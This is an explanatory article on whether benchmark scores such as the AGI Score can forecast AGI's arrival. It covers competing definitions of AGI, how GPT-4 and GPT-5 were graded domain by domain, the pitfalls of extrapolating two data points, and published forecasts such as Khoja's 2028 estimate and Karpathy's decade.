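# Can benchmark scores tell us when AGI will arrive?

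## What must be true for a score to say when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Researchers broadly agree on that much, but they differ over which tasks count, which humans to compare with and how to check. Forecasters, AI companies and investors still give dates for AGI's arrival, often citing test scores as evidence. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, proposed a score designed to measure how close AI systems are to AGI, from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. It gave 27% to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, its 2025 successor. It is tempting to extend a line through those two scores to 100% and read off a year.

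Most such forecasts start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system gets the same tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to repair, and the result is usually a percentage. Because the set is fixed, the comparison is fair but narrow. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus grant that benchmarks help researchers track progress, but add that each one tests particular abilities under controlled conditions that leave out most of the real world.

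A composite score is one attempt to get around the narrowness by combining results on several tests or abilities into one number. Whoever builds it must decide what to include and how much each part counts. For example, a system that scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in memory gets 60 if the two count equally, but 50 if memory counts double. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score combines ten abilities, each worth 10%.

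A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It should spread probability over a range of dates to show how uncertain the forecaster is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People often quote only the median, 2047, which leaves out the 10% chance of arrival within four years of the survey and the 50% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2047. Forecasters who share a median can still disagree widely. One may be nearly sure of the late 2040s, while another thinks next year and never are both realistic possibilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review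 that language models drafted and human researchers checked, advises planners not to treat forecasts as point estimates.

"Arrival" also needs defining, because a laboratory may have a system with a given ability well before many people use it, and people may use it for years before it affects wages or output. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, since they are forecasting different events. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the delay for AI may be shorter. A test score bears most directly on whether the ability exists, and less directly on when people will use it or when it will affect the economy.

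### Where the term came from, and what people mean by it

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains an early use, perhaps the first, of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off a new arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people can use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle, and he did not require the systems to be conscious. His definition combines being as able as a human brain with being able to take over a human's work, two ideas that later authors separated.

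Somebody else popularized the term. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, because their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the individual words, because no real system is ever totally general and "intelligence" is poorly defined.

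The people who adopted the term "AGI" were outsiders at first. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked of building thinking machines during the AI winter of the 1990s, one of the field's slumps, risked looking like a crank. By September 2026, when Musser's article appeared in *Scientific American*, the term had influenced how trillions of dollars were invested, and its meaning had shifted.

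Four families of definition matter here:

- AGI is an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, which is the definition behind the AGI Score.
- AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter.
- AGI is a system that learns new skills efficiently, an approach that follows the AI researcher François Chollet in looking at how a system copes with tasks it has never met.
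- AGI is a system that can do all or nearly all of the work of AI research, and so speed up the building of its own successors.

Not everyone would call all four AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, call a system that runs AI research on its own "Recursive AI" and distinguish it from AGI.

The choice of definition can change the verdict on a system even when the facts about it stay the same. Aguilera Briones used several definitions to judge the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, drawing on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under the psychometric definition (the kind behind the AGI Score) and the skill-learning definition. There was no verdict under the economic definition because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking.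 Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so this is better as an illustration than as a measurement. However, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" that could settle the matter.

### Expectations have a history of their own

The research firm Gartner coined the term "hype cycle" for a pattern in how expectations of a new technology change. Early demonstrations attract attention, and expectations rise well beyond what the technology can do at the time. People are then disappointed, and interest collapses. Expectations recover more slowly, to a level closer to the technology's real worth, as users learn what it is good for.

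AI's booms and winters have roughly followed the hype cycle. But the cycle does not determine how high expectations will go or how long a slump will last, and a particular technology may skip the slump or never recover from it. The cycle also describes only expectations, and a technology can improve steadily while its reputation collapses, so spotting hype does not show that AGI is far off. It is still a reason to ask when someone made a forecast and what the mood was at the time.

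### From a score to a date

The simplest forecast from the AGI Score assumes steady growth. The score rose from 27% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, or 15 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take a little under three years, which would put AGI in 2028.

For 2028 to deserve belief, four things must be true:

1. The score measures the ability it names.
2. The top of the scale is AGI.
3. The past rate of gain continues.
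4. The people who report and read the score do so without distortion.

The same four conditions apply, with different numbers, to any benchmark or composite that somebody extends into a date. All four must hold together. If a forecaster thinks each is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If any of them fails, the arithmetic is no longer a reason to expect AGI in 2028, but AGI could still arrive that year or sooner.

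The first condition concerns what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model may answer a question correctly because its training data contained that question or a near copy, a problem known as contamination. It may also rely on a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot store lasting memories but can appear to remember because it can process a huge amount of text at once. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth of ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

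Inflated scores shift the forecast date mainly when the inflation is greater for later models. Suppose, for illustration, that contamination accounted for 10 of GPT-5's 57 points and none of GPT-4's. The true gain would be 20 points in two years instead of 30, the distance left would be 53 points instead of 43, and the date would move from 2028 to 2030. If contamination had added 10 points to both scores, the gain would still be 30 points, and the date would slip by only about eight months.

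Even a perfectly accurate score can be used to forecast AGI only if reaching the top of its scale means reaching AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define the top of the AGI Score as AGI, but that settles the matter only for people who accept their definition. They say the score does not directly predict automation, so for an investor who takes AGI to mean machines that can do most paid work, a forecast of 2028 is about a different event, and the one the investor cares about might come years later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which would make the same forecast too late. On many benchmarks, a full score means only that a system has answered every question correctly. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests of skill learning, cautions that even a full score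 on ARC-AGI-3 would not by itself prove AGI.

The date also depends on how quickly scores rise after 2025. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the scores for 2023 and 2025 cannot show whether progress between them was steady, let alone whether it will stay steady. If the pace fell by half after 2025, the last 43 points would take nearly six years and the date would be about 2031. If the pace rose by half, the date would be about 2027.

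There are good reasons to expect AI progress either to slow down or to speed up. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another AI winter: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, and new regulation. The hype cycle could also contribute to a slowdown, because investors who lose faith stop paying for the computers on which progress has depended. But progress could speed up if AI systems take over more and more of AI research, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

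The people who report scores, trade on forecasts or define AGI may have a stake in the result. A company can publish only its best results. If laboratories had reported everything in 2023 and only their best runs in 2025, part of the apparent gain would come from the change in reporting, even if no one had lied. Financial interests can also distort the forecasts that readers compare with scores. Sarma and colleagues observe that traders with a stake in AI may have reason to move the price in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, to change the narrative about timelines, and that markets on distant events have so little trading that a rich trader could do it. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when its arrival can be announced, which can change company valuations and trigger regulation. An interested party's definition may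 still be correct, but it is less independent, much like a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it.

Readers can also distort a result, by treating a median as a promise or by trusting a score more in a boom than they would in a slump. Distortion by people can affect the other conditions too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that as the financial stakes of benchmark results have risen, developers have more often trained their systems on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations of them. Where that happens, commercial pressure has damaged the measurement as well as the reporting, and the 41% above no longer applies, because it was calculated as if the four conditions were independent.

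## How is the AGI Score calculated, and what did it find?

Hendrycks and colleagues based the AGI Score on their definition of AGI, which requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility is the range of things a mind can do, and proficiency is how well it does them. A chess program lacks versatility however well it plays, and a chatbot that could discuss any subject, but only as well as a ten-year-old, would lack proficiency. To turn the definition into a number, they took from psychology a list of the abilities that make up human thinking and a way to test each one.

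### Why the score follows human intelligence tests

The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, that is evidence of a shared ability. Psychologists find these groups of related tests with a statistical method called factor analysis. CHC arranges the abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom.

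Hendrycks and colleagues based the score on human psychology because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they chose CHC because they consider it the best-tested model of human intelligence. Since around 2000, nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have followed CHC, explicitly or implicitly. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC, is one of the paper's authors. The researchers also wanted each test to isolate one ability. On an ordinary benchmark, a system can sometimes make up for a weak ability with a strong one, so a good result does not show which abilities it has.

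CHC has critics among psychologists, and a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. In people, skill at solving unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same may not be true of AI systems. Since they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine, they give each of the ten domains a weight of 10%.

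| Domain (10% each) | What it tests | A sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete? |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to following long documents and writing essays | Count the r's in "raspberry" |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | Find the chance that a flight is overbooked |
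| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that learned routines don't cover | Find the rule behind a grid of patterns |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned from recent experience | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other activity |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding stored knowledge quickly, without making things up | List uses for a pencil for one minute |
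| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | Trace a path to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | Close a row of browser tabs one at a time |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. The smallest step on the scale is one point, or 1% of the total.

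### How a system earns points for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts, with different weights and different kinds of pass mark.

Deduction, worth 2 points, means reaching a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. In one sample puzzle, everyone in a small group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai. David knows both, so he must have a master's degree and come from Shanghai. A system can earn both points by correctly answering 86% of the questions on LogiQA 2.0, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that score as the human level.

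Induction, which means working out a rule from examples, is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker has to find the piece missing from a grid of patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, which they present both as pictures and as descriptions in words. They average a system's results on the two sets and compare the average with a human population. For each format, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at or above the 90th. Because the puzzles are private, a model is less likely to have seen them in training, but outsiders cannot repeat this part of the grading exactly.

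Theory of mind, worth 2 points, is the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. In one example question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether Mary knows this. Presumably she doesn't, although the reader does. The system has to reach the human level on two benchmarks of such questions, which is 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other.

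Planning is worth 1 point. One sample task is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The pass mark is 90% on each of two benchmarks, one made up of such plans and the other involving stacking blocks.

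The last point is for adaptation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right or wrong. The rule then changes without warning, and the test-taker must work out the new one. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point.

GPT-4 earned none of these ten points. GPT-5 earned seven, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, 2 out of 4 for induction and nothing for adaptation.

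### How a system earns points for remembering

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it later. The grader must test recall in a new session, with outside tools such as internet search switched off. In the original session, the system could reread the earlier conversation, which would test its working memory instead. Most of the sample tasks put about 48 hours' worth of other experiences between learning and recall, and some put a week's worth.

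Associative memory, the ability to link previously unrelated things, carries 4 points. Two are for links across text, images and sound, such as remembering which name goes with which face. Another is for remembering preferences. If a user asks once for the Oxford comma, the system should still be using it a week later. The fourth is for remembering procedures. The tester might teach the system an invented cipher, give the cipher a name and later ask for a message in it.

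Meaningful memory is worth 3 points and tests whether a system remembers the gist of something. The system has to remember the plot and the characters' motives from a new 3,000-word story and from a film. It also has to recall past conversations with a user, including which of two topics came up first.

The other 3 points are for verbatim memory, or exact recall. One is for recalling short sequences, such as a limerick or a phone number, and another is for recalling sets, such as a list of 10 to 20 words. On the word list, the system must name at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it names must have been on the list. The third point is for recalling the layout of a picture, such as a circuit diagram.

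GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia, because the user has to explain the background again in every new session. They call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI.

### People do the grading

To calculate a model's AGI Score, a person judges whether it can do a large collection of tasks described by Hendrycks and colleagues, using the best tests available at the time. There is no program that anyone can run on a new model to get the score. Passing the benchmarks they name is often necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a system may pass the theory-of-mind benchmarks, and the grader may still decide that it lacks the ability. Even where a passing score is enough, as with LogiQA 2.0, the grader must check that the model hasn't memorized the answers. The grader can do this by rephrasing the questions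 or asking similar ones that the model is less likely to have seen.

This has an advantage over a fixed benchmark because a grader can switch to another test if developers train on one, without changing the definition of the ability. But some of the tasks leave much to the grader's judgement. Two points depend on whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or robotic, with no numerical pass mark. Memory is harder to judge because some chatbots save notes about their users and load them into later conversations. A grader might give the chatbot several points for memory if the notes count as part of the system, but would give it none if they count as an outside tool.

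Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They publish one score per model, without a margin of error. The first version of their paper gave GPT-5 58% and a later version gave it 57%. A one-point revision hardly matters, since regrading a single narrow ability would be enough to cause it, but two independent graders' scores could differ by much more.

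Because of the pass marks, a score of 57% means that GPT-5 met enough of them to earn 57 points, not that it answered 57% of the questions correctly or is 57% as intelligent as a person. Visual reasoning, worth 2 points, requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, which include reading charts and telling the time from clock faces. A system with 81% on four of them and 79% on the fifth gets zero, as does a system with 20% on all five. The 4 points for not making things up require an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with search switched off. A model that cut its error rate from 60% to 10% would be far more reliable but gain no points, while a later drop from 5.1% to 4.9% could earn all four.

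### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
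| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

GPT-5's domain scores are very uneven, which the paper calls a "jagged" cognitive profile. It has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the strong domains are those where a model can draw on huge amounts of training data. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 10 were in memory storage, 7 in speed, and 6 each in visual processing, working memory and memory retrieval.

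Of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 17 points came from reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. At least 12 more came from the new ability to process images and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 as unable to process either, so it scored zero in both perceptual domains and on every part of working memory except text. GPT-5 gained 10 points in the perceptual domains and 2 for visual and cross-modal working memory. Developers can add these abilities only once, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend to later years.

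Scores in three domains were the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5. On speed, both models earned points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The other seven items include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 couldn't do the ones that needed images or sound, and GPT-5 was too slow at them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and note that it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. These tests penalize unnecessary thinking time, so a model that takes longer to get hard questions right can do worse on speed.

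GPT-4 and GPT-5 got the same score for memory retrieval because both could produce ideas and words quickly, but both made things up too often to pass the SimpleQA threshold. GPT-5 could still have been more accurate than GPT-4 without being accurate enough to pass.

Progress in one domain can also show up only in another domain's score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 handled long documents better. That improvement appears under reading and writing, where GPT-5 earned a point for document-level comprehension that GPT-4 had missed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. The ten scores are therefore not independent measurements, though they are useful for finding weaknesses.

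### When one ability stands in for another

A system with a profile this uneven can still look capable in every area because engineers work around its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two at length.

The first, mentioned earlier, is the use of a long context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, in place of long-term memory. A programmer can paste in a large project's whole codebase, and the model will then answer as if it knew the project well. But it has learned nothing lasting, so the programmer must supply the code again next time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this approach is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal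 weights as it gains experience.

The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. This reduces errors, but in their view it hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no private memory that it can update as events unfold. They don't regard a database of documents as a substitute for learning from experience.

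Hendrycks and colleagues don't count workarounds as memory, even though people also keep notebooks and look things up without seeming less intelligent. They think the workarounds fail on long tasks, which could soon change if context windows become cheaper and more reliable. Their other reason follows from their definition of AGI. A well-educated adult who loses a notebook still remembers much of last week, and the AGI Score is supposed to measure whether a machine has that ability itself. The memory tests therefore take place in a new session with outside tools switched off. A customer has little reason to care how a job gets done, so somebody who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job should test the whole system, including workarounds, and may get a more favourable answer.

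### What the score leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally but say that other weights could be reasonable. Different weights would visibly change the score. GPT-5 would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%, if speed were left out and the other nine domains counted equally. It would have 57 out of 110, or 52%, if memory storage counted double.

They also warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system might score 90% with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Simple addition doesn't reflect this, since ten points in mathematics fully make up for ten missing points in memory. They therefore recommend publishing each domain's score alongside the total. Other ways of averaging the domains would penalise a zero more heavily.

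Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses the same ten domains, counts six physical or sensory domains of human ability that they excluded. The score covers sight and hearing but not touch or motor skill, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do a physical task such as making a bed. The closest the score comes to including movement is handling a virtual mouse.

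The AGI Score also doesn't measure economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that income is a poor sign of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They use the name "Replacement AI" only for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The score leaves out most specialised professional know-how. Its examples are in English, some assume an American upbringing, and its knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

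The "well-educated adult" is a demanding standard. Although a system only has to match the average well-educated adult on the speed tests, it must reach the 90th percentile of a human population to earn full marks for induction. In science, it needs the top grade in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take for college credit. That grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better. Full marks in mathematics require competition problems and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. Many graduates would probably fall short, so an AI could be as capable as a typical graduate and still score below 100%.

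### No published score for newer models

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year, because hard problems such as hallucination and continual learning remained unsolved. The published scores do not show how much closer newer models have come to 100%. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for a later model seems to have appeared elsewhere. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still takes its figures for machine ability from the 2025 table.

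Other researchers could grade a newer model, since most of the tasks are public. But they would need their own induction puzzles and would have to decide how to handle voices, saved notes and the other unclear cases. Unless they also regraded GPT-5, a difference between its 57% and the new score could come partly from the change of grader.

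## Can the AGI Score be extended to a date?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the 30-point rise between their scores took about 2.4 years, or 12.5 points a year. Counting in whole calendar years gives 15 points a year, which overstates the pace. If the score keeps rising by 12.5 points a year, it will reach 95% in about August 2028 and 100% in about January 2029. The main forecast that uses the AGI Score takes 95% as the threshold.

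The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that whatever produced the last 30 points can produce the next 38 at the same speed. The individual domain scores give several reasons to doubt this.

### Where the next 38 points would have to come from

In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked and which developers can add only once. Without those ten points, the rate falls to about 8.3 points a year, and the date for 95% moves to early 2030. That correction may go too far, since GPT-5 still lacks ten points in vision and hearing, and developers might add those as quickly as the first ten.

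Another ten points came from mathematics and from reading and writing. GPT-5 has full marks in both, so all further gains have to come from the other eight domains. The table below extends each domain's trend separately.

| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked | Gain per year since GPT-4 | When the trend reaches full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | 2.9 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 4 | 2.5 | Early 2027 |
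| General knowledge | 1 | 0.4 | Around the start of 2028 |
| Visual processing | 6 | 1.7 | Early 2029 |
| Working memory | 6 | 0.8 | Late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | Never |
| Speed | 7 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | 0 | Never |

The last three domains account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in any of them. If each domain's trend continues, the total therefore stops at 77%. A straight line through the totals reaches 95% in August 2028, but the domain trends add up to about 73% at that date.

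"Never" is too strong, because the pass marks can hide progress. The method would also have failed badly in 2023. Earlier OpenAI models would presumably have scored zero for hearing, as GPT-4 did, so the trend pointed to another zero in 2025, but GPT-5 scored six. A domain can go from nothing to more than half marks once developers work on it. The straight line through the totals assumes that such jumps will keep coming, in new domains, at the same average pace. That assumption has some basis, because laboratories do move their effort to whatever holds their products back, but two totals don't show which gap will close next.

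Research with other tests has also found uneven gains. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared six Google and OpenAI models on eight mental abilities. The two Gemini 3 models had the highest averages, mostly because they scored higher on planning and the control of information. The six models differed relatively little in knowledge and language. Several were small, cheap versions, so the comparison is a poor guide to how fast models are improving, but a single rate of progress would have been a poor description of such uneven differences.

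The projected date also depends on the shape of the curve. Each of the four curves below passes exactly through 27% in March 2023 and 57% in August 2025.

| How the score grows | Score in August 2026 | When it reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| By the same percentage each year (about 37%) | 78% | Spring 2027 |
| By the same number of points each year | 70% | August 2028 |
| Along an S-curve, slowly at both ends | 69% | Summer 2030 |
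| By closing the same share of the remaining gap each year (about 20%) | 66% | Spring 2035 |

The dates for reaching 95% are eight years apart. A third score might not help distinguish between three of the four curves, because their predictions for August 2026 are within about four points of one another, and two graders could easily disagree by that much about the same model.

### Judging each gap separately

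Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use a better method, which is to look at what GPT-5 cannot do and ask how hard each problem is. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors of the AGI Score paper, and Laura Hiscott works for AI Frontiers, the publication that ran their article. They sort the advances that AI might need into three kinds:

- "Business-as-usual" research and engineering, which improves models bit by bit.
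- A standard breakthrough, on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem before answering.
- A paradigm shift, on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

They think business as usual will probably close every gap they discuss except long-term memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough. They think none of these gaps is likely to need a paradigm shift.

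Their best evidence comes from vision tests. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that pace, models would have matched the average person by about the middle of 2026. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a scene from a few views, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%.

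These are large gains, but they don't show what business as usual can do. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model. By Khoja and Hiscott's classification, the period therefore included a standard breakthrough, which may account for some of the improvement. The same is true of the whole 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The evidence is much thinner for what researchers call world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in videos are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott mention that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, thinks this ability may need more fundamental advances. They reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, so large gains on IntPhys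 2 would not surprise them. They may be right, but they can't point to an upward trend on IntPhys 2 as they can on SPACE.

They argue that the remaining problem in on-the-spot reasoning is mostly vision. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles that the AGI Score uses to test induction, when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles after he enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a change that a person would hardly notice. If they are right, better vision would raise scores in two domains.

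They think progress on hearing depends mainly on companies' priorities. The startup Sesame AI built voice models that far outperformed those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies could do better if they tried. Their argument for progress on speed is that models have become faster and cheaper every year at a given level of performance.

Hallucination looks harder, since GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, far above the 5% allowed for a pass. Khoja and Hiscott are encouraged that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, at close to human rates. Anthropic's progress is decent evidence that the problem is tractable.

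They have no test result that shows progress on memory storage, and instead cite interest from the people who run the laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing ability, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that users want it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a model might update its own weights during a conversation. These remarks show that well-funded people are working on the problem. But all three men have products to sell, and their remarks are weak evidence about when anyone will solve it.

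### From judgements to probabilities

From this analysis, Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast is his alone. In a later, undated note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the "latest batch of models" had made him more confident in the same numbers.

The two AGI Scores and the benchmark results are measurements, though the AGI Scores also involved people's judgement. The sorting of gaps into three kinds is expert opinion supported by some data. The probabilities are also opinion, since no formula converts 70.8% on SPACE into a 50% chance by 2028. Someone who accepted every test result could say 25% instead without making an arithmetic error. Khoja's 50% date falls within a few months of the straight line's August 2028, but this is weak confirmation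 because the line moves so easily.

Anyone who gives a 50% chance of a model passing 95% by the end of 2028 must also give at least a 50% chance of a large advance in memory storage by then. A model with full marks in every other domain and none for memory storage would score 90%, so it would need more than half of the memory points to pass 95%. The chance of a memory advance must be higher if the other gaps might stay open. For example, if those gaps have an 80% chance of closing in time, independently of memory, the chance of a memory advance must be 62.5%.

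Khoja gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, so he must expect the yearly chance of the missing breakthrough to rise. If that chance stayed constant, 50% by the end of 2028 would imply about 68% by the end of 2030. The chance might rise, for example, if more money goes into memory research or fewer other gaps are left to close, but these are further judgements not based on the scores.

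The forecast's accuracy could also depend on whether the grader counts a chatbot's saved notes as memory. If they count, ordinary engineering might add several points to the score without any breakthrough.

Some of this detail got lost as the forecast spread. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the organisation where Khoja works, reported a 50% chance "that AGI will be released" by the end of 2028 but left out the 95% threshold. The headline of ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028") left out the probability as well, although the article gave the threshold and both probabilities in its last paragraph.

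### Karpathy's decade

A few days before Khoja and Hiscott published, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that AGI was about a decade away and complained of "over-predictions in the industry". Khoja and Hiscott wrote partly in response. They concede that Karpathy may define AGI differently, so some of the disagreement could be about what the word means. Khoja's forecast also leaves a 20% chance that no model passes 95% before 2031, so it doesn't rule out Karpathy's date. But the two central estimates, late 2028 and about 2035, are far apart, and the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are compatible with both (the fourth curve in the table above gives 2035).

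Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can forecast a breakthrough. When engineers improve something with known methods, past gains are a reasonable guide to future ones because the same causes still apply. But until somebody finds the idea behind a breakthrough, nobody knows how much work remains, so a record of zeros in memory storage is as consistent with a solution next year as with one in 2045. The best argument for Khoja's view is that AI got a breakthrough of roughly the required size in 2024, and that many more people are now looking for the next one, with much more money. But one past example is weak evidence of how often breakthroughs happen, and even weaker evidence of whether the next will concern memory.

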